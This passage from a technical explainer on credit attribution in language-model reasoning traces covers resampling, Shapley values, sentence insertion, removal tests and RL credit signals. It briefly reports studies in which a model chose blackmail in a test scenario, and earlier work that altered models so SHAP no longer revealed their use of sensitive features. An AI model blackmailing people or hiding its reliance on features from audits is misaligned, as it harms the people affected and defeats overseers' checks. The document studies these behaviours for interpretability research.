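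Mismatches accumulate across gaps. If the mismatch at each gap is at most δ, whatever text came before, the total mismatch over k gaps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. The last column below uses k = 72 because the average coalition in a 144-sentence trace lacks half of the sentences.

| Mismatch at each gap | 1 gap | 2 gaps | 5 gaps | 10 gaps | 72 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
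| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 | over 0.99 |

These are worst cases. Unfamiliar text often leaves the outcome unchanged, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

A mismatch of 10% is still a strict standard. Pinsker's inequality, which relates total variation to KL divergence, guarantees a mismatch that small only if the KL divergence is at most 0.02. The per-token divergences add up, so in a sentence of 29 tokens they can average at most about 0.0007. Two different language models will almost certainly differ by more than that.

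For blanks or a handwritten sentence, Q puts all its probability on one text that the model almost never writes, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound does not rule out any error. Lin and colleagues show that two models that make identical predictions on every realistic input can still get different credits if the fillings are unrealistic. Earlier researchers had used this to modify models so that SHAP no longer revealed their reliance on sensitive features.

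Lin and colleagues also studied how errors in v(S) affect credits. If no value is off by more than ε, no credit is off by more than 2ε, whether we use leave-one-out, the Shapley value or a single order. When the errors are unrelated, the Shapley value averages many of them out and is the least sensitive of all rules based on orders, while a rule with a single order, such as forward resampling, is the most sensitive. However, forward resampling of a model's own trace has no mismatch errors. Mismatch errors are also seldom unrelated, since broken text tends to push the outcome in the same direction.

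### Inserted sentences

The bound allows any error for handwritten text, so only experiments can show how large the error is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces from the blackmail test and from a similar scenario about whistleblowing. The sentences were meant to deter the model, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical question. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from other traces by the same model. To get a fourth kind, called resampled, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

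The first three kinds barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour completely. Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. These are the results for blackmail:

| Source of the sentence | No local effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Change of plan |
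|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But most of the difference came from acknowledging them more often, and it changed its plan only about three to five percentage points more often. The local results are therefore weaker evidence than the blackmail rates. The third row shows that a sentence by the same author can still be off-distribution because it comes from a different context.

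The handwritten sentences in this comparison were general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while the resampled ones responded to the reasoning just before them. Some of the difference may therefore come from relevance, and a person could also write a more relevant sentence by being more specific.

In the local results on maths problems, unlike those on blackmail, resampled sentences had no effect more often than handwritten ones (32.3% of cases against 9.2%), although their average effect was still the strongest (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context. The blackmail results therefore don't justify a general rule that handwritten edits have little effect.

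In a 2026 presentation, Macar and colleagues attributed the weak effects to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites inserted text because it treats that text as irrelevant or not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues likewise found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models often return to their usual answer after inserted text without reporting that anything was wrong.

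### Errors that don't spread

Gao's post *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* contains an earlier test of error correction. Gao took correct solutions to school maths problems, picked a random number in each, and changed it by up to 3 in either direction. The model then rewrote everything after that number. If it had followed the text literally, nearly every answer should have been wrong.

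| Model | Accuracy before the edit | Share of answers still correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 before chat training | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

With 100 cases per model, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is too large to be chance. GPT-4 still recovered 65% of the time on problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, which suggests that it didn't recover just by knowing the answers already.

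A commenter suggested that the model treats the wrong number as a typo and carries on with the one it expected. Gao thought that this and computation that doesn't appear in the text were both possible explanations, and warned that wrong digits take the model off-distribution. The test shows that GPT-4 could often do without the number as written, but not that the number had no role in the original solution.

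In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger test with nine open reasoning models. They cut correct traces at five points, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. The changes included a correct step by another model, a false mathematical fact, and a paragraph from Wikipedia. For nearly every problem, most models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

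The models often began to recover by expressing doubt. About 15% of sentences in unchanged traces expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most changes before returning to normal within about five sentences. The researchers had selected problems that all the models could solve, so the high recovery rates may not hold for harder ones.

Paraphrasing the trace reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues had another model rewrite everything up to the cut, which removed many of the hedges. The reasoning models continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences, and seven of the nine wrote shorter traces. So replacing a step with one that means the same can change the outcome through style alone. However, paraphrasing also altered more text than the other changes, which affected only the last step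 before the cut.

Small cues can matter as well. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning a tenth of the way through the trace. Adding the word "Wait" after it raised the share of problems that the models solved most of the time by about 20 percentage points.

### Telling a mismatch from a bad trace

A model may do worse after another model's text because the text is unfamiliar or because it is lower quality. We can separate these causes by giving both models' traces to each model. Better traces should help both models, whereas unfamiliarity gives each model an extra advantage on its own traces.

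Von Recum and colleagues report results from such a comparison. They cut traces at 30%, applied their changes, and let the same model or a different one continue.

| Trace written by | Continued by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Continued by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 97.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 99.3% |

Both readers do about two points better with QwQ-32B's traces. The two own-text results add up to 164.6 and the two swapped ones to 164.2, so the extra advantage models get from their own text is only 0.4 points in total. The other two pairs of models give 1.0 and 1.1. The stronger model's success rates are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a mismatch to show.

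*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also compared an earlier and a later training stage of one model. The source of the reasoning affected the probability of the correct answer in much the same way for both versions. Both also answered at least 98% of the problems correctly without any reasoning, so this task too was easy. Foreign text may therefore do little harm on easy problems. This doesn't contradict the blackmail results, where the model's decision could go either way.

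### Which way the bias goes

Error correction makes credits too small. Suppose the rest of a solution depends entirely on one number, but the model repairs a wrong value with probability r. Replacing the number then lowers the success rate by only 1 − r. With Gao's figure of r = 0.68 for GPT-4, the measured credit is 0.32.

Incoherent text can make credits too large, because the credits then include the damage from the replacement itself. This applies to the blanked comma in the earlier film review and to the paraphrased traces. Long recoveries can also make credits too large. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by 158% for the median model, so a tight token limit would make many slow recoveries count as failures.

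Incoherence can also move credit from one step to another in a Shapley value. Suppose a trace has three steps and none of them matters, because the model succeeds from every prefix. But whenever a kept step follows regenerated text, the mismatch makes the model fail 20% of the time. The value is then 1 for the four coalitions that are prefixes and 0.8 for the other four.

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
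|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Every number in the table should be zero. Leave-one-out makes two useless steps look important. The first step gets a positive Shapley value because it removes a gap, and the last gets a negative one because it follows a gap. The Shapley values still have the correct sum because the complete trace and the empty coalition involve no mismatch under left-to-right removal, so checking the sum can't reveal this bias.

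In a trace of 144 steps, the same penalty would shift the first and last Shapley values by only about 0.001, because nearly all coalitions would have it and it would cancel out. Each leave-one-out credit except the last would still be 0.2 too high. Shapley values in long traces are distorted more by damage that varies between coalitions.

Both kinds of bias can affect the same step, so a small credit may include two larger errors that cancel. One control is to replace the step with a paraphrase. Any change in the outcome then comes from the wording or the procedure, since the content is the same.

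### Moving a trace to a prompt without its hint

Sometimes researchers want to study the mismatch itself. A model may follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and they may want to know how much of the hint's influence has passed into the reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this using multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

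They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations for each i. Uᵢ is the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer. The difference Uᵢ − U₀ measures how much the first i sentences alone change that share when the prompt has no hint.

In most traces the share rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the rise. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in the traces with hints.

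Some of the rise comes from the choice of traces. All of them end in the hinted answer, so the share has to be high by the time that answer appears in the text, whatever led the model to it. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. The gradual shape of the curve is more informative, because it shows that a model without the hint continues the biased reasoning instead of rejecting it at once.

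One could also continue the same prefixes with the hint still in the prompt. If Hᵢ is the share of these continuations that give the hinted answer, Hᵢ − Uᵢ measures how much the hint still adds beyond the text written so far. Differences between neighbouring values of U are forward resampling credits for the model without the hint, so they don't explain how it behaved when it wrote the trace with the hint.

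### Checks and remedies

The quickest check is to measure how probable the kept text is after a gap is filled. We compute the probability of the tokens in the later steps and compare it with their probability in the original trace. A large drop means that those steps no longer fit the text before them. This check doesn't require generating any text beyond the filling.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a similar check on film reviews. They trained language models to rewrite selected words so that a classifier changes its verdict. They counted an edited review as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of original reviews. The table gives the results for Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose chat model, with three ways of selecting the words.

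| How they replaced the selected words | Off-distribution reviews |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by an editor | 1–11% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Blocking the model's attention to them | 63–81% |
| A placeholder for a masked word | 93–99% |
| A placeholder for an unknown word | 97–100% |

Blocking attention leaves the text intact but still produces unusual inputs. This is a concern for the sentence-to-sentence effects that Bogdan and colleagues measured that way. The choice of replacement also affected how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests ranked attribution methods. For the chat model, the three editors gave similar rankings, while the other replacements disagreed. For a version of the model trained specifically to classify the reviews, every replacement passed the check and the rankings agreed.

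Passing such a check doesn't make a replacement unbiased. The editors try to change the verdict, so their text can look natural and still differ from what the model would have written. In *Thought Branches*, an AI agent used token probabilities to construct the inserted sentences, but these worked less well than resampled ones. A contradiction can also have little effect on the average log-probability. One digit with a probability of 0.001 in a 30-token sentence lowers the average by only about 0.23, so it is better to check the least likely token as well.

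A more reliable remedy is to select among the model's own samples, as Macar and colleagues did. To find out what happens when the model expresses doubt at some point, we sample many sentences there and keep the doubtful ones. They appear in the same proportions as in the model's own writing, so the only mismatch comes from errors in judging their meaning. This works only if the model writes such sentences often enough. If it expresses doubt once in 10,000 attempts, a handwritten sentence may be the only practical option, and the result then shows how the model reacts to an intervention.

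If the replacements come from another model, we can sometimes correct for this by taking a weighted average of the outcomes, where each replacement z has weight P(z)/Q(z). *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes this technique, importance sampling, as a common way to handle mismatched rollouts in training. For attribution, the weight has to be the product of the ratios for all the replaced tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a ratio for one token corrects only the choice of that token, not the distribution of the text before it.

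Products of many ratios vary widely. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tokens are roughly independent, 100 replacements of 30 tokens each are about as informative as seven samples from the right distribution. Reweighting therefore suits short replacements from a similar model. Reweighting can't help with blanks, because no weighting turns them into text that the model would write.

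The last remedy is to use fewer unnatural coalitions. Using only prefixes removes the mismatch but turns the calculation back into forward resampling. Grouping sentences into large blocks is a compromise. In a random order of 144 sentences, the average coalition has about 24 places where a kept sentence follows a missing one, compared with 1.5 such places between blocks when there are ten blocks. Blocks that end where one part of the solution is complete are better, because the text after them is less likely to refer to a number that has changed.

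## Checking the results and choosing a method

Nobody knows the true credit of a sentence in a real trace, so researchers test attributions indirectly. The most common test removes the words or steps with the highest credit and measures how far the outcome falls. If the attribution is good, removing these parts should lower the outcome more than removing others. But a method has an advantage if it removes text in the same way as the test.

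### Removal tests and input marginalization

Kim and colleagues used a removal test to support input marginalization, which scores a word by averaging over substitutes from BERT. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated the method with six tests and three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (e-SNLI), and questions about a passage (MultiRC). They added a simple baseline that Kim and colleagues had left out, which deletes the word without replacing it.

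Two of the tests remove the top-ranked words one at a time, until 20% of the text is gone, and track the classifier's confidence. One test deletes the words, and the other replaces each with BERT's most likely suggestion. Each score summarizes the confidence across these steps, so a lower score is better.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
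|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Replaces them using BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2 | Deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI | Replaces them using BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |

Each method ranks first when the test removes words the same way the method does. On both datasets, input marginalization ranked first of four methods in the BERT test and last in the deletion test. Kim and colleagues had relied on the BERT test.

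Two further tests retrain the classifier on text without the top-ranked words, so that its training data also contains gaps. After 10% of the words were deleted, the new classifiers were 74.6% accurate when leave-one-out ranked the words, 76.2% when input marginalization did and 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. The difference between leave-one-out and input marginalization was the only significant one in six comparisons (p = 0.037), and one such result in six could easily be luck. Retraining also changes what is being tested, because a new classifier may rely on different words from the original.

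The fifth test compares the credits with words that people had highlighted. Leave-one-out agreed with people slightly more than input marginalization did on film reviews and much more on MultiRC, where its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.23 against 0.09. But a classifier can rely on words that no person would highlight, so this test mainly measures how plausible an explanation looks. Pham and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that input marginalization is better than deleting the word, which is a fair reading of the six tests together.

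### Words that are easy to guess

The last test randomizes the classifier's final layer, which should change the credits a lot if they describe the classifier. On SST-2, the credits from input marginalization changed sign 62% of the time, compared with 71% for leave-one-out.

An example from e-SNLI shows why. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, BERT gives the original words "hot", "air" and "balloons" probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9877 and 0.9628 when guessing them. Resampling gives all three almost no credit, even when the classifier's weights are random, because of the factor (1 − p) derived earlier. Averaging over BERT's suggestions for "hot" can change the prediction by at most 0.0003, however the classifier uses the word. The problem is widespread, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about half to two thirds of the time, depending on the dataset.

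Forward resampling credit contains the same factor, but its low values correctly show that the model under study was likely to write the step anyway. With BERT, a low credit may only show that the word is common in that position in English. The same problem arises if an analyst saves compute by using a second model to write the replacement steps.

Pham and colleagues also found that realistic substitutes help when many words are missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so filling the gap with BERT could prevent only a small loss. LIME, which deletes about half the words at random and fits credits to the results, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions made LIME slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, but did not improve its agreement with people. Shapley coalitions also leave out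 half the steps on average, so the choice of filling probably matters more for them than for leave-one-out.

These experiments used small classifiers from several years ago, but later work on language models suggests the same conclusion. *ICE* (2026) tested credits based on attention in Llama 3.2, on a task like e-SNLI. The credits scored 86.4% when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it filled the gaps with retrieved text. On long film reviews, most models scored higher with retrieved text, so neither test is always easier. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a method that directly measures the effect of zeroing a feature should set the upper limit in a deletion test based on changes in probability.

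*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods under identical perturbations. This makes the scores comparable but still favors a method that uses the same perturbation itself. It is safer to run the test with two kinds of removal and trust a ranking only if it holds for both. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the test must also re-score the quantity that the attribution is meant to explain. For credits based on final answers, this means generating new rollouts rather than computing the log-probability of the old text.

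### Does a removal test favour Shapley values?

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares exact Shapley values with simpler credits for the parts of a "skill", the written instructions an AI agent follows for a type of task. Liu and colleagues divided three skills into blocks, with 10 for offer letters, 9 for factory scheduling and 11 for dialogue parsing. They deleted every possible combination of blocks and ran the agent on three test cases each time. The ten-block skill required 1,024 versions and 3,072 runs.

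They then removed the blocks that each method ranked highest. Success fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with leave-one-out, testing each block alone, random removal, or the least core (another rule from game theory).

However, the test did not measure how the complete skill performs without the removed blocks. It averaged the success rate over all coalitions that lack them. For a single block i, some algebra shows what this rewards. Half of all coalitions contain block i and half do not. If βᵢ is the difference between the average values of the two halves, then

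average value without block i = average value of all coalitions − βᵢ/2

Removing the block with the largest βᵢ therefore does the most damage in this test. Game theorists call βᵢ the Banzhaf value, and it averages a player's marginal contribution over every coalition with equal weights. The Shapley value averages over the same coalitions with unequal weights, while leave-one-out uses only one of them. So at the first removal, the test favours Shapley values by design.

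The choice of test can matter a lot. For example, suppose blocks 1 and 2 are duplicates, and having at least one of them adds 0.6 to the success rate. Block 3 independently adds 0.2. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the leave-one-out credits are 0, 0 and 0.2.

| Blocks removed | Chosen by | Success with all other blocks kept | Average over all remaining coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8 | 0.55 |
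| 3 | Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 1 | Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.10 |

When one block is removed, leave-one-out does better on the ordinary test and the Shapley value does better on the averaged test. When two are removed, the Shapley value does better on both because it gives credit to both duplicates. This advantage matters to someone who wants to remove several blocks from a skill at once.

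The comparison in *SkillShapley* was uneven in other ways too. With three test cases, a success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so leave-one-out credits have at most seven possible values, and some must tie when there are nine or more blocks. Liu and colleagues count these ties against leave-one-out. But it used only 11 of the 1,024 versions of the ten-block skill, and more test cases would have broken many of the ties. The removal test also used the same cases as the credits, so a block that looked valuable by luck would look valuable again. A better test would remove blocks from the complete skill and run the agent on new cases.

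The individual credits are still informative. A block of code specifying when the scheduling agent should try another machine got 0.116, while a sentence explaining why Word splits up placeholder text got −0.019. Liu and colleagues found that useful blocks tended to connect a condition to an action, whereas background facts often did little. They also warn that removing any step from a tightly linked procedure can break the whole procedure, so a large credit may only show that the procedure can't run without that step.

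### Credits as training signals

Reinforcement learning can test attributions without removing text from the final evaluation. During training, a model becomes more likely to repeat steps with positive credit and less likely to repeat those with negative credit. GRPO, a widely used method, gives every token in a response the same credit. If more precise credits are better, models trained with them should learn faster or reach higher scores.

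*VinePPO* (2024) tested forward resampling credit in this way. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to predict prefix values. On maths problems, that network ranked possible next steps barely better than chance. *VinePPO* estimated the values from rollouts instead, and its models consistently outperformed those trained with PPO. Both methods estimate prefix values, so this is good evidence that rollouts estimate them better than the network did.

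Bao and colleagues found a similar problem with predicted prefix values when they used credits to train a model that finds the first error in a solution. They compared two sets of labels, neither of which came from rollouts. Labels from differences between predicted prefix values gave an F1 score of 35.5, compared with 50.2 for their Shapley-style labels. They attribute the lower score to prediction errors, which can flip the sign of a small credit. But the Shapley-style score fell to 36.1 when the question no longer received a share of the credit, so most of the gain depended on including that share.

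Three more recent papers train models with credits related to the Shapley value. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's contribution by rearranging the reasoning steps into alternative chains. Across seven benchmarks, it outperformed GRPO, two other outcome-based methods, and the rollout-based methods *VinePPO* and SPO. It raised accuracy by up to 11.6% and cut token use by up to 18.1% compared with "vanilla" methods, but these figures don't show its margin over *VinePPO*. *SSVPO* also uses steps with zero credit to shorten the reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement. Its credits differ from the Shapley values described earlier, which keep every step in its place in the text.

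In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (OSPO), Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite shoppers' search queries. To assign credit to each phrase, they searched with only some of the phrases and measured the quality of the results. This avoids much of the off-distribution problem because a search engine can handle a partial query. The scores below measure ranking quality from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

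| Model and dataset | OSPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, general shopping | 0.522 | 0.418 | – |
| 7 billion parameters, fashion | 0.436 | 0.379 | – |
| 3 billion parameters, fashion | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, fashion | 0.361 | 0.307 | 0.333 |

OSPO won every comparison in the table, but none of its competitors used rollouts from the middle of a response. The results therefore don't show whether OSPO would beat forward resampling.

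They also provide little support for Shapley's axioms for dividing an outcome fairly, because OSPO's credits break two of them and are evidently still useful for training. Nath and colleagues use only coalitions of neighbouring phrases and give each the same weight. In the majority vote among three players, this formula gives credits of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The middle player gets twice as much as the others despite having the same role, and the credits sum to 4/3 instead of 1. When Nath and colleagues allowed coalitions with gaps, as the ordinary Shapley value does, the score fell to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best setting in those experiments.

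Training results are also weak evidence about explanation for a mathematical reason. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, crediting every step with the whole outcome produces the same average update as forward resampling credit. The two credits for a step differ on average by the prefix value just before that step, which doesn't depend on what the model writes next and so cancels out. But the whole outcome is useless as an explanation because it gives every step the same credit. More precise credits help training mainly by reducing noise.

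### Counterfactual Shapley values and traces

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tests its method in small simulated environments, not on language models. The method replaces some of an agent's actions with those of a baseline policy and simulates what would have happened. In one environment, the first of 100 actions determines whether a late action or a coin toss decides the reward. Several existing methods did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the new method beat them all when the noise was substantial.

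A second environment requires a long series of correct actions. The new method was the only one that worked when the series was longer than ten actions, but it also needed a technique that replays the most important parts of past attempts. With 16 simulated alternatives per attempt, it needed fewer attempts than its competitors, but not less simulation in total.

In a third environment, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. All 13 of its actions got similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour, but the moves after the door got almost none when the baseline was to take the shortest path, ignoring walls. Any report of such credits should therefore state the baseline.

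Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that their credits leave the average training update unchanged. The earlier example where two coins must both show 1 contradicts this. After a first toss of 1, their formula gives the second toss 0.375 if it shows 1 and −0.375 if it shows 0, while forward resampling gives 0.5 and −0.5. The average update for that toss has the right direction but is a quarter too small.

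The method also behaves differently on a trace. It keeps an original action only if the agent is in the same situation as before, and otherwise has the agent choose again. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far. Once one step changes, the text never matches the original again, so the model rewrites everything that follows. The value of a coalition then depends only on how many steps it keeps from the start without a gap. If we ignore the chance that the model rewrites a step identically, the Shapley value becomes

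φᵢ = Σ over t ≥ i of (Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁)/t

Each step's forward resampling credit is split equally among that step and all the steps before it. This requires only prefix values, so it avoids off-distribution text. But if the third of three steps raises the chance of success by 0.6 and the first two do nothing, all three get 0.2, and the credits no longer show which step was decisive.

### A procedure for choosing

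The choice of method should start from the question.

| Question | Credit | What replaces missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model's chance of this outcome change? | Forward resampling | New text from the same model |
| What would have happened without this thought? | Filtered resampling, with repeated removal if the thought returns | The same model's rollouts that lack the thought |
| What would happen if someone edited this step and kept the rest? | Fixed-context leave-one-out | The proposed edit |
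| How much did each block of instructions contribute? | Shapley value | Deletion, or the text the prompt would otherwise contain |
| How should parts of a trace share credit, regardless of their order? | Shapley value over a few large blocks | Left-to-right removal |
| How well does each part predict the outcome? | Shapley value | Conditional removal |

For most questions about a single chain of reasoning, the first row is the best place to start. It gives the clearest account of the model's own behaviour and avoids unfamiliar text. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

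1. **Fix the steps and the outcome before computing anything.** For Shapley values, this includes any grouping of steps into blocks.
2. **Run a small pilot.** About 20 rollouts from the prompt will show whether the outcome varies. If it doesn't, a filtered credit or a direct edit may be more useful than forward resampling.
3. **Set the budget from the smallest credit that matters.** The standard-error formula from the section on cost gives the number of rollouts. For a whole trace, use changepoint detection and save some rollouts to recheck the largest credits.
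4. **Test the code on a case with a known answer.** The earlier example in which step 2 copies a coin toss from step 1 is easy to simulate, and the code should reproduce its credits.
5. **Measure the noise.** Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, recommends repeating runs that should be identical. Two batches from the same prefix should differ only by chance. A larger gap suggests a problem with the software or the settings.
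6. **Check the filling.** If any kept step follows new text, run the probability check from the section on bias. Then repeat the most important comparisons with a second kind of filling.

With about ten blocks, it is practical to run every coalition, but using the same number of rollouts for each is inefficient because the Shapley formula gives the most weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. For ten blocks and a yes-or-no outcome, one rollout for each of the 1,024 coalitions gives a Shapley value a standard error of up to 0.11. Increasing this to 100 rollouts for each of the 22 coalitions that contain no blocks, one block, all but one block or all blocks raises the total to about 3,200 rollouts, but lowers the standard error to at most 0.04.

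If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking whether they explain the same outcome in the same units, then whether they fill gaps in the same way and whether a larger sample would remove the difference. The disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. For traces, the analyst should also compare the orders in which the methods add steps.

### What to report

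Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. The table shows the main items, adapted to traces. The example is invented. The full checklist also covers the axioms a method satisfies and its known failure modes.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, prompt and sampling settings | The same model and temperature for the trace and all rollouts |
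| Steps | The unit and how the text was divided | 144 sentences, split automatically before the analysis |
| Outcome | What a rollout scores and who or what scores it | 1 if the final answer is 19, otherwise 0, scored by exact match |
| Filling | What replaces a missing step | New text from the model, including repeats of the original step |
| Orderings | Which orders or coalitions the average covers | Written order only |
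| Rollouts | Number per point, token limit and share that hit the limit | 100 per point, 16,000 tokens in total, 1% cut off |
| Errors | Uncertainty, number of steps searched and result of any recheck | Standard error up to 0.07; largest of 144 credits 0.42, or 0.36 with 400 new rollouts on each side |
| Repetition | How often the model writes the same step again | 30% of rewrites repeated the meaning of the top-ranked sentence |
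| Checks | Tests of the code, the noise and the filling | Coin example reproduced; two batches from the same prefix differed by 0.03 |
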